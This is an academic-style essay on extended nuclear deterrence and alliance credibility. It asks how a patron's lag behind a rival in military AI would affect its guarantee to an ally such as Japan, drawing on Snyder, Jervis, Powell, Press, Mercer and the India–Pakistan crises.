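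The biggest difference is that NATO was behind in numbers, not technology. The United States led the Soviet Union in computers, aircraft and submarines, and NATO's members were much richer than their opponents. They could have paid for the larger armies McNamara wanted but mostly chose not to. A patron that lagged far behind in AI might not have that choice, because more money would not quickly buy the missing capability.

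The Soviet advantage was also comparatively easy to see. Satellites could count missile silos, and arms control treaties could limit them. Even so, NATO assumed for years that it faced about 175 full Soviet divisions. McNamara's analysts later found that many were badly undermanned, as Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith recount in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). An AI lead would be far harder to measure, because much of it would consist of software that nobody outside the leading state had seen. A patron might learn how far behind it was only in the first days of a war. The leader would also be unsure how well its untested systems would work, which might make it more cautious.

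NATO also had time to adapt. It took more than six years to go from Kennedy's first proposals to an agreed strategy of flexible response, and four years from the dual-track decision to the first missiles. The balance between the two armies changed slowly enough that these measures still made sense when they were ready. If an AI lead grew from a few months to several years while allies were negotiating, the response they agreed on could be out of date.

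## Does nuclear stalemate free the stronger side to use conventional force?

In 1977 Helmut Schmidt feared that Soviet tanks would matter more once the superpowers' nuclear arsenals cancelled each other out. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder had already explained the logic, known as the stability–instability paradox, in his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". If starting a nuclear war would be suicide for both sides, neither will start one over a limited attack, so a limited attack becomes safer to launch. Snyder concluded that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance" (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith 2021, *No paradox here*).

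If Snyder was right, a guarantee would do little to protect Japan once China had much better conventional forces. China could seize Okinawa and rely on its own nuclear weapons to deter the United States from escalating.

Robert Jervis accepted the logic but thought it ignored accidents. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued, as Schelling had, that an attacker could never be sure a limited war would stay under control. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), he wrote that the paradox would hold only if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other". During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. According to Jervis, this convinced Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to continue.

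Snyder and Jervis cannot both be entirely right about the same two states at the same time. In the earlier example, any risk of nuclear war above one per cent would deter China. Snyder's argument requires China to think the risk is below one per cent, and Jervis's requires China to think it is higher.

Both views could still be right, but about different attacks. Landing on an empty islet might carry a one in 100,000 risk of nuclear war, and invading one of Japan's main islands a one in 20 risk. Nuclear stalemate would then free China to use force up to a certain level, and the disagreement is about where that level lies. China and the United States may also judge the risk differently. Japan would be worst off if China thought a battle would stay limited and the United States feared it would not, because China would then attack and the United States would hold back.

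Jervis thought the extreme Snyder described would be hard to reach. If leaders came to believe crises were safe, they would provoke more of them and take bolder steps, which would make crises dangerous again.

### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) combines both ideas in one model. A nuclear-armed challenger chooses how much force to use against a nuclear-armed defender. Using more force improves the challenger's chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also makes escalation more likely. The defender then decides whether to resist in a way that raises that risk further.

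Suppose taking Okinawa is worth 100 to China and a nuclear war would cost it 9,900. If an attack has a chance w of succeeding and a risk r of causing nuclear war, its expected value is:

(1 − r) × w × 100 − r × 9,900

China can launch a small attack, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war and a value of about 20. It can also launch a full attack, which has a 60 per cent chance of success without an AI lead and 90 per cent with one. The value of a full attack depends heavily on the risk that it leads to nuclear war.

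| Nuclear risk of a full attack | Value without an AI lead | Value with an AI lead | Best choice with an AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 40 | Full attack |
| 1% | −40 | −10 | Small attack, worth 20 |

When the risk is 0.5 per cent, the AI lead raises the value of China's best option from 20 to 40. When the risk is one per cent, the lead is worth nothing, because China would choose the small attack with or without it. **The value of a conventional advantage therefore depends on how much nuclear risk a state must run to use it.**

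The example also illustrates Powell's version of the paradox. He calls the nuclear balance less stable when the risk rises more steeply with the force used. A less stable balance makes large wars less likely but small ones more likely, just as China switches from a full attack to a small one when the risk doubles. Snyder's argument, by contrast, implies that instability should discourage small wars as well as large ones.

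Much of this disagreement depends on which state is attacking. Instability restrains a stronger state that wants to attack, but it also protects a weaker attacker from the stronger state's full response. Powell's main example is Pakistan, which he thinks can get away with low-level attacks on India because India is afraid to use its larger army.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, defines instability differently, as either side having an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In that model, instability makes conventional war much less likely, which is closer to Snyder's view.

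### How a weaker state can make force riskier to use

A state that cannot match its opponent's weapons can try to make those weapons more dangerous to use. In the example, the United States makes a full Chinese attack unattractive by doubling the nuclear risk of attacking, even though China would still probably win the battle.

Pakistan has done something similar, adopting a posture that *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional threats between nuclear-armed states, calls "asymmetric escalation". A state with this posture sends nuclear weapons into the field early in a crisis and lets lower-level commanders decide when to use them. An attacker then has to avoid hitting those weapons, which limits the targets it can strike and makes it less likely to win. North Korea went further in 2022, announcing that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack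 endangered its nuclear command system, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for an "optimum instability", because too little instability would encourage conventional attacks and too much could lead to disaster.

A patron has a further problem, because it runs the same risk of nuclear war as the attacker. If the United States cared too little about Japan to accept a one per cent risk, raising the risk to that level would make it unwilling to fight. If China knew this, it could attack without expecting American resistance.

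Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds the same problem in a formal model. Nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides. Because it makes war worse for the attacker, a defender can sometimes manage with fewer conventional forces. But a defender that might otherwise give in may need more conventional forces to be willing to fight. Schram thinks this helps explain why Eisenhower found it hard to replace troops with nuclear weapons.

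### The statistical dispute

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found support for the paradox. When both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them fell sharply, but the two states took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed most of this in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less aggressive below the level of war. They agreed that pairs with only one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict, but not that they had more wars. They attributed the extra conflict to nuclear-armed states acquiring wider interests, rather than using nuclear weapons as a shield for attacks on stronger opponents.

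One reason for the disagreement is that Bell and Miller controlled for earlier conflict. India and Pakistan, for example, fought over Kashmir before either had nuclear weapons. A study that ignores this history may attribute their hostility to nuclear weapons, although the hostility came first and may have been why the two countries built them.

Another difficulty is that nuclear-armed pairs are rare. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 contain 44 of them, observed for 1,115 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year). Pairs without nuclear weapons account for 513,622 pair-years. If nuclear-armed pairs fought one war per thousand pair-years on average, the chance of seeing no wars in 1,115 pair-years would still be about one in three, so even a perfect record of peace would prove little.

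Estimates from so few cases can be extreme. Bell and Miller note that earlier work implied two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. A single borderline case can also change the estimate. The 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan killed just over 1,000 people, close to the usual threshold for a war of 1,000 battle deaths.

Bailo and Goldsmith think both studies used the wrong comparison. On a conflict scale whose highest recorded value is 7, pairs of nuclear-armed states averaged 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. But most of the pairs without nuclear weapons resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. The nuclear-armed pairs also vary widely. They include allies such as Britain and France, and 25 of the 44 had no recorded conflict.

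They therefore tried a method called synthetic control. For each of three pairs of states (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States), they combined other pairs into an artificial pair with a similar history of conflict before nuclear weapons. They then compared how much conflict the real and artificial pairs had afterwards. Only one of the three real pairs fitted the paradox.

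*Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (Suh 2022) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data. Their remaining evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive weakened when Suh allowed for differences between pairs of states. Suh still found evidence that other states were less likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed ones.

These studies do not show that nuclear stalemate generally causes conventional conflict. They also provide little direct evidence about guarantees, because most of them compare states by whether they have nuclear weapons. Powell's argument is about how quickly nuclear risk rises as a state uses more force, and that rate can differ greatly between two pairs of nuclear-armed states.

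### Kargil in 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February and March 1999, Pakistani troops secretly occupied empty mountain posts on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. By May they were 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-administered territory, overlooking a highway that supplied Indian troops.

India had the stronger conventional forces but used them cautiously. According to *Threading the Needle*, the government at first sent only infantry, and a minister opposed air strikes on 18 May for fear of escalation. A week later the prime minister approved them but forbade pilots to cross the Line of Control. Indian troops had to attack uphill, and their first assault on Tololing ridge failed. They captured the ridge in June and Tiger Hill, another important peak, on 4 July. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif,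 flew to Washington to seek help ending the fighting, and Pakistan announced that day that it would withdraw.

Kargil partly supports each side of the argument. Snyder would have expected Pakistan's conventional attack to happen despite nuclear weapons. India's caution fits Jervis's view that fear of escalation restrains smaller wars. Powell's argument can explain both, since the risk India faced in using a large force against Pakistan may have made a small attack seem safer to Pakistan.

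However, nobody has established that nuclear weapons were the reason for India's restraint, and no record of the decision is clear enough to settle the matter. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast two scholars' explanations. Paul Kapur relies on the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly doubts that world opinion could have outweighed public anger and an approaching election, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason.

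India also nearly abandoned its restraint. Malik recalled that it came closest to widening the war in late May, when its attacks were failing. India could stay on its own side of the line because it eventually won there.

The central argument of *Threading the Needle* is that a conventional threat against a nuclear-armed state succeeds only if the state making it can win without crossing lines that would cause dangerous escalation, and can retaliate if its opponent uses nuclear weapons. The paper finds 13 such threats since 1958. The five that succeeded all met both conditions. Two of the other eight are from Russia's war on Ukraine, whose outcome is undecided.

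India's threats failed in its next crisis with Pakistan. After militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 people and stop militants from entering Kashmir. The conventional and nuclear balances had changed little since Kargil, but this time there were no Pakistani troops on Indian territory to expel, and India had no limited operation that could have forced Pakistan to comply.

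The theory's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because whether a state had a workable limited option is a matter of judgement, and it is easier to conclude that one existed after seeing a threat succeed. The comparison between 1999 and 2001 is stronger evidence than the overall count, although India also demanded more in 2001.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India used force much more freely in 2025. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. India said it had hit only militant camps, not military facilities. Pakistan shot down some of India's aircraft, and both countries sent drones across the border.

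On 10 May, India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied that any meeting was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

Snyder's argument fits the change since Kargil fairly well. In 1999 India and Pakistan each had about eight warheads, and India would not let its pilots cross the Line of Control. By 2025 each had well over 100, which made a successful first strike much less plausible, and India attacked deep inside Pakistan. But the fighting lasted only four days and neither side sent in ground troops, so fear of escalation may still have limited the conflict.

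Technology could also explain the change. Accurate missiles and drones let India damage targets in Punjab without sending in an army, which would have threatened Pakistan's survival in a way that a missile strike on a camp did not. In Powell's terms, India could do more damage at the same level of nuclear risk. The strike near Rawalpindi shows how quickly that benefit can disappear, because Pakistan's nuclear forces also have their headquarters there.

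India, the stronger side, did not clearly gain from the fighting. Pakistan made no concession comparable to its withdrawal from Kargil, and within months both governments were claiming victory.

### How an AI lead would change the trade-off

In the Okinawa example, a full attack with an AI lead was worth 40 to China at a nuclear risk of 0.5 per cent. If AI also cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, the attack would be worth 80. But if China disabled American command networks as well, and this raised its chance of success to 95 per cent and the nuclear risk to two per cent, the attack would be worth about −105. China would therefore be foolish to choose this plan, even though it is militarily stronger.

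Soviet tanks would have had to advance through Germany to take it, which would have given NATO time and reasons to use nuclear weapons. An AI lead would be more useful to China than those tanks were to the Soviet Union if it let China win without the same risk of nuclear use. For example, drones could disable ships around Okinawa without attacks on the Chinese or American mainland, and better targeting could help commanders avoid hitting radars that the United States uses to detect nuclear attacks.

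AI might also reduce the risk by making wars shorter. Schram assumes that accidents and misunderstandings accumulate as a war goes on, and that one-sided wars end sooner. In his model, the probability that a war becomes nuclear is:

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

Here p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear escalation, and α measures how quickly wars end by conventional means. If n is 0.1 and α is 1, an evenly matched war has a 2.4 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. If the defender has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, the figure falls to 0.9 per cent. A large AI lead could therefore weaken the "threat that leaves something to chance" by shortening the war, which leaves less time for escalation.

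Speed might have the opposite effect, though. Schram says later research should examine whether rapid decisions or a larger opening attack increase the risk. Horowitz and colleagues warn that fighting at machine speed and trusting automated systems too much could make unintended escalation more likely. A two-day war might be safer than a two-month war, but not if each side had only minutes to interpret the other's attacks.

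An AI advantage would be less useful to an attacker than tanks if using it threatened the patron's nuclear forces, and the attacker may be unable to avoid threatening them. The Modern War Institute notes that the American nuclear command system consists of more than 250 separate systems, and that it is unclear how closely they will be connected to conventional systems that use AI. A cyberattack meant to blind ships near Okinawa could spread to a network that carries nuclear orders, and even if it did not, American leaders might be unable to tell.

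A lagging patron could exploit that uncertainty by running its conventional and nuclear forces through the same networks. China would then have to give up some of its best cyberattacks or accept a much higher risk of nuclear war. But the United States would also be more likely to mistake a limited attack on its ships for the start of a nuclear one.

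## Are commitments judged by past conduct or by present power and interests?

Before attacking Okinawa, China would have to guess whether the United States would fight. It could judge by how the United States has treated its allies, or by how strong the United States is now and how much it needs Japan. If governments judge by past conduct, a long record of loyalty could sustain the American guarantee after the United States fell behind in AI. If they judge by present power, the guarantee would start to weaken as soon as the gap was large enough to affect a war.

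### Schelling on saving face

Schelling made the best-known case that reputation matters in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought a country's commitments were interdependent, so that if the United States abandoned one ally, Soviet leaders would expect it to abandon others. A country's reputation for action, he wrote, was "one of the few things worth fighting over". On this view, the American soldiers who fought in Korea from 1950 also helped protect West Germany.

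Presidents have often acted on this theory. In May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*. President Ford sent marines, partly to show that the United States would still fight after Vietnam. Forty-one Americans died in the operation, although Cambodia was already releasing the crew.

The theory that commitments are judged by past conduct implies that the United States should sometimes fight for places it cares little about. This would be a particular problem if the United States had fallen behind in AI, because the fighting would use up forces that it might need to defend Japan.

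### Why allies and enemies may read the same act differently

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) applies a finding from psychology to governments. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character, but behaviour they like to circumstances.

| What the patron does | What its enemy concludes | What its ally concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | The patron is resolute | Circumstances made it stand firm |
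| Backs down | Circumstances made it back down | The patron is irresolute |

Suppose the United States declines to fight over a disputed reef. If Mercer is right, China would be pleased and assume the reef wasn't worth a war, while Japan would be alarmed and conclude that Americans are unreliable. By the same reasoning, the record of a patron that lagged in AI would do little to reassure its allies, who would remember every retreat and give little credit for loyalty, though its past firmness might still impress its enemies.

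Standing firm can also alarm an ally. The New Republic cites Mercer's finding that French leaders worried less about American weakness in Korea than about American resolve, which they feared would start a major war over a place of little strategic value. Iain Henry similarly argues that allies want a patron to protect their interests, not to be loyal to everyone.

Mercer's detailed cases come from the European crises before the First World War. Russia gave way in 1909 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, but in 1914 the German chancellor still thought Russia might well fight for Serbia. This fits Mercer's claim that enemies don't treat a retreat as a sign of character. But Russia had rebuilt much of its army by then, so its growing power could explain the German estimate just as well.

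Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) examined how Soviet leaders and analysts interpreted American successes and failures in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. They did not infer from those outcomes how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia. According to The New Republic, Hopf's work suggests that the Soviet Union was surprised the United States had sacrificed so much in Vietnam for something only loosely connected to its interests.

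Hopf's finding is consistent with a more limited kind of reputation. Months after Saigon fell, Cuban troops with Soviet support intervened in Angola's civil war. Soviet leaders may have thought that Vietnam had made Americans reluctant to fight in poor, distant countries, while still expecting them to defend West Germany.

### Press's current-calculus theory

Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). His current-calculus theory holds that a state's threat or promise is believable if the state has the power to carry it out without unacceptable harm to itself and enough at stake to want to, and that its past conduct makes no difference. To test this, Press read records of private discussions between leaders and their advisers during crises. If reputation mattered, leaders and advisers should have cited their opponents' past conduct and taken an opponent less seriously after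 it had backed down.

Press's first cases are the crises before the Second World War. Britain and France had let Germany take Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that his enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich. Press thinks the remark makes reputation look more important than it was, because most of Hitler's reasoning concerned the military balance, including how little Britain and France could do to help Poland and how far they still had to go in rearming.

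The Berlin crises provide a better test because Khrushchev repeatedly failed to carry out his threats. The six-month deadline he set in November 1958 passed without action, as did a later one. Press used American and British records to see whether officials stopped believing him, and found that they took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and his advisers still feared that Khrushchev would respond to American action by moving against West Berlin.

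**Even if Press is right, falling behind in AI need not destroy a guarantee.** The power that made Khrushchev's threats credible was largely nuclear, and a lagging patron would still have its nuclear weapons. But it would lose the ability to defend its ally without heavy losses. On Press's theory, the guarantee would then depend more on how much the patron had at stake and whether it would accept a greater nuclear risk. His cases also concern threats made by an enemy, so they provide only indirect evidence about promises to an ally.

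### What happens to countries that back down

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo think Press looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time. They argue that leaders use their opponent's record before a crisis to judge how much it cares. Once the crisis starts, leaders discuss the opponent's interests and latest military movements, and have no reason to mention its record again.

Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate and not fight. Someone who read only the records of the crisis would see Argentine leaders saying that Britain didn't care enough about the islands, but wouldn't see where they had got the idea.

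In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries get challenged in the first place, using data on 2,332 militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. These disputes include threats and border violations as well as wars. A country that yielded without using force got a bad-reputation score of 1 the following year, which then fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had yielded the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some countries are involved in more disputes, and so have more chances both to yield and to be challenged. After the researchers allowed for this, the risk still more than doubled. When they left out challenges from the state to which the country had yielded, the increase was about 60 per cent, so countries that had only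 watched it yield were also more likely to challenge it.

Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely. The effect of yielding over other issues was much smaller and not statistically significant. Replacing the leader who had backed down made no clear difference. A country that had not fought and won in the past ten years was 50 per cent more likely to be challenged than one that had done so the year before.

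Press could explain some of this without reputation. A government may yield because its army is deteriorating or because the public no longer cares about a disputed province. Other states may notice the same weakness and exploit it, even if they ignore the retreat. The study controls for national capabilities, but its index measures factors such as population and industry, and would not reflect a recent loss of resolve or a failing air force.

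Evidence about threats to allies is more mixed. Huth and his co-authors found that giving in to an opponent made later trouble with that opponent more likely, but often that bullying the opponent did too. Vesna Danilovic found that a patron's interests in a dispute were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it would deter an attack on another state. A critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, accepted that past behaviour probably influences adversaries but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

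### How observers judge resolve when they know the facts

An experiment can separate the effect of past conduct from the effects of power and interests, which history cannot do. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment, which describes countries in a dispute and varies many of their traits at random. A strong country is then as likely as a weak one to have backed down before. If participants still expect a country that backed down before to do so again, its military strength can't be the reason.

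Ordinary Americans used nearly all the information available to them to judge resolve, giving considerable weight to capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. This supports neither the strict version of Press's theory nor the idea that reputation outweighs everything else. They also expected democracies to be less resolute than autocracies. A group of elite decision makers shared that view of democracies and interpreted costly signals much as the public did.

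The result about democracies is bad news for Japan, because its patron is a democracy and China is not. But participants were told how strong each country was, whereas a government facing an AI lead would have to work that out itself.

### American credibility after Afghanistan

China's government-run *Global Times* called the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 a heavy blow to American credibility and said the United States had abandoned allies before (RAND, *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere*, 2021). China is a rival with an interest in making American allies nervous, so this public commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believed.

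*Inconsequential setback* (2024), an article on Chinese assessments of American credibility, describes the withdrawal's impact as "elusive". In a survey experiment published in 2024, D.G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko gave some participants a message about the withdrawal and measured participants' confidence that the United States would support South Korea militarily. The message had no statistically significant effect on either of the two publics surveyed, and confidence rose slightly if it changed at all.

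One explanation is that leaving Afghanistan freed American forces for use in Asia. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, distinguishes a patron's willingness to act from its ability. A retreat may suggest that a patron is less willing to fight, but leave it more able to fight elsewhere. If the United States fell behind in AI, giving up a lesser commitment might therefore make its promise to Japan more believable, which is the opposite of what Schelling's theory implies.

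*Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble, 2026) uses broader surveys, from 24 countries, to study how the withdrawal affected views of American leadership. This is a different question from whether people expect American commitments to hold, since someone could think the evacuation was a disgrace and still expect the United States to defend Japan.

Afghanistan is also a poor test of whether reputation matters. The United States fought there for 20 years and then left, which showed both persistence and a limit to it. It had no mutual defence treaty with Afghanistan and much less at stake there than in Japan, so even someone who firmly believes that reputation matters might expect the withdrawal to have little effect on East Asia.

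### How often allies fight for each other

Early studies found that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that many treaties apply only in specific circumstances. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, obliged the United States to defend Pakistan only against communist aggression, so India's attack in 1971 was not covered. Leeds, Long and Mitchell took such terms into account and found that states had kept 74.5 per cent of the alliance promises tested by war between 1816 and 1944.

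Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in a 2018 article and found that states had kept half of all such promises, a much lower share than in the earlier count. *Measuring alliance reliability*, Storm's 2023 report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives figures for defence pacts which imply that the share kept fell steeply after 1945.

| Period | Defence promises tested by war | Kept | Rate |
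|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Whole period | 102 | 42 | 41% |

By this measure, the United States kept none of its promises after 1945, but Storm could identify only five American cases. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan. The United States escorted Taiwanese supply ships, but in the data, a state counts as joining a war only if it loses at least 100 people in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops.

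The count leaves out alliances that prevented attacks, so Fearon's objection to studies of crises applies here too. Wars tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19 per cent of those active from 1945 to 2003. No case involves NATO. It invoked its defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacker was not a state.

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives a newer and more favourable estimate, that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. It also reports lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases produced much of that result. The 14 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the United States would fight for Japan.

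If governments kept a simple tally of broken promises, an American record of zero out of five should have done visible harm, yet most American alliances have lasted. Governments may still care about a partner's record in a less mechanical way, since Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note in War on the Rocks that countries which honour their alliances find partners more easily and get better terms.

In an article for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, Mark Nieman and Douglas Gibler argue that an ally's reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to break a promise, not on whether it is a democracy. If so, the promises the United States kept while it was the strongest power would be a poor guide to what it would do after falling behind.

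### When past conduct matters most

Press accepts that reputation matters if leaders use an opponent's history to work out its interests or power, and his critics Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think this is mainly how reputation works. They disagree about how often leaders do this, but both positions imply that a state's past conduct should matter most when direct evidence of its interests or power is poor.

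Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States is committed to Japan. They then consider an earlier crisis in which it stood by another ally. A committed patron would have done so 80 per cent of the time, and an uncommitted one 40 per cent, because it might have had other reasons to fight. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the United States is committed rises to:

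(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67 per cent

If good intelligence about American politics had already led Chinese leaders to put the chance at only 5 per cent, the same record would raise it to just under 10 per cent. The evidence is as strong as in the first case, but it changes their estimate by less than five points instead of 17.

Past conduct can also affect estimates of power. According to an article in War on the Rocks, optimists about the Afghan withdrawal underestimated how much past operations shape expectations of an army's future performance. A rival that ignored American promises might still study how well American forces had fought.

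### An AI lead that is hard to measure

Because an AI lead is so hard to measure, Chinese leaders might know that their models were better without knowing how many American ships those models could help them sink. By the reasoning above, they should then pay more attention to how the United States had behaved before. To deter them, that record would only have to keep them from being nearly certain that the United States would not fight for Japan.

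American victories won with older weapons would be weak evidence of how the United States would fare against a state with much better AI. Its history of defending Japan would still be evidence of how much it cared about Japan. But a president who kept a promise when doing so carried little risk has not shown that he would keep it when he might lose a fleet, so China could reasonably discount the loyalty the United States showed during its years of superiority.

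Uncertainty could instead favour whichever state people believe is ahead. If nobody can measure military AI directly, governments may judge it by public test scores or spectacular demonstrations, and assume that the country with the best models also has the best weapons. China would then gain influence from its reputation for technology, whether or not its weapons worked.

The "missile gap" shows how this can happen. After Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and for almost four years he benefited because many Americans mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

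He never got West Berlin, though. The United States responded to the supposed gap by building more missiles, and soon had far more than the Soviet Union. The imaginary Soviet lead thus frightened the United States but did not make it abandon the city. A bluff about an AI lead might last longer, but China would still have to trust its systems enough to start a war. Japan might begin looking for other protection on much weaker evidence than China would need to start that war.

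## Do the same measures reassure allies and deter adversaries?

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, said that five per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent (quoted in Rapp-Hooper and Brooks 2013, *Extended Deterrence, Assurance, and Reassurance in the Pacific*). These figures were a rule of thumb and not based on measurement. He was still explaining this "Healey theorem" in 1986, in GBH's *Interview with Denis Healey*.

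### Why an ally wants more certainty

The five per cent comes from the attacker's decision, in which a small chance of catastrophe outweighs a modest gain. An ally instead has to decide whether to rely on its patron or do something else, such as build its own nuclear weapons or make a deal with the enemy.

Call the cost of that alternative A, and the ally's loss if the enemy attacks and the patron stays out D. The ally thinks the chance of an attack is a, and the chance that the patron would fight is q. If it relies on the patron, its expected loss is a(1 − q)D. Relying on the patron is the better choice only if this is less than A, which means:

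q > 1 − A/(aD)

With D at 100 and A at 5, the ally's answer depends heavily on how likely it thinks an attack is.

| Chance of attack, in the ally's view | Credibility the ally needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 95% |
| 50% | More than 90% |
| 10% | More than 50% |
| Below 5% | None |

An ally that treats an attack as certain needs Healey's 95 per cent confidence that the United States would retaliate. But if a five per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the Russians, they won't attack whether or not the Europeans feel safe, so an ally with complete faith in deterrence needs very little confidence. Allies ask for more because they are thinking about what happens if deterrence fails.

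If China led in AI, Japan would think an attack more likely and would have less confidence that the United States would fight. In the example, raising the chance of attack from 10 to 50 per cent raises the credibility Japan needs from 50 to 90 per cent, while American credibility is falling.

The formula also assumes, too generously to the patron, that the ally loses nothing if the patron fights. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes a Japanese participant in a strategy discussion who was confident that the United States would retaliate for a North Korean attack but added, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead."

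Santoro and Glosserman concluded that Healey's theorem no longer held. They argued that allies trusted the United States and that the harder job was convincing North Korea, China and Russia. Much of their evidence concerned provocations too small for a nuclear response, such as Chinese patrols near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Their claim that allies felt reassured also dates from October 2016, a month before Donald Trump first won the presidency. In *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), Creedon thought that allies wanted more reassurance than at any time since the Cold War, and that American enthusiasm for providing it might be waning.

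### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally can also have too much of its patron's support. Glenn Snyder's 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* describes an ally's fear of abandonment, in which its partner leaves it to face its enemy alone, and of entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. If Japan lets the United States put more missiles on Okinawa, it will be harder for the Americans to stay out of a war over Japan, but also for Japan to stay out of an American war with China.

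Firm support also carries a risk for the patron, because it may embolden the ally. In July 1914 Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, partly because it feared losing its only dependable major ally. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia later that month. The United States was more careful with South Korea, whose president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to conquer the North. When the Senate approved a defence treaty with the South after the Korean War, it attached a statement that the United States had to help only if the South came under external attack.

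Scholars disagree about how often small allies drag great powers into wars, which is known as entrapment. *Dangerous allies* (2025) notes that, according to some of the most authoritative work, this is exceedingly rare. But it could be rare because patrons take the danger seriously and usually protect themselves, as the Senate did.

A patron may also want its allies to stay a little nervous. Blankenship points out in his doctoral dissertation that reassurance reduces the patron's bargaining power, since an ally that feels sure of protection has less reason to pay for its own defence. Luebkemeier (2025) writes that a nuclear commitment has to be credible to the adversary, tolerable to the patron and reassuring to the ally. He suggests, based on NATO's history, that balancing the patron's needs and the ally's can be harder than convincing the adversary, which is close to Healey's view.

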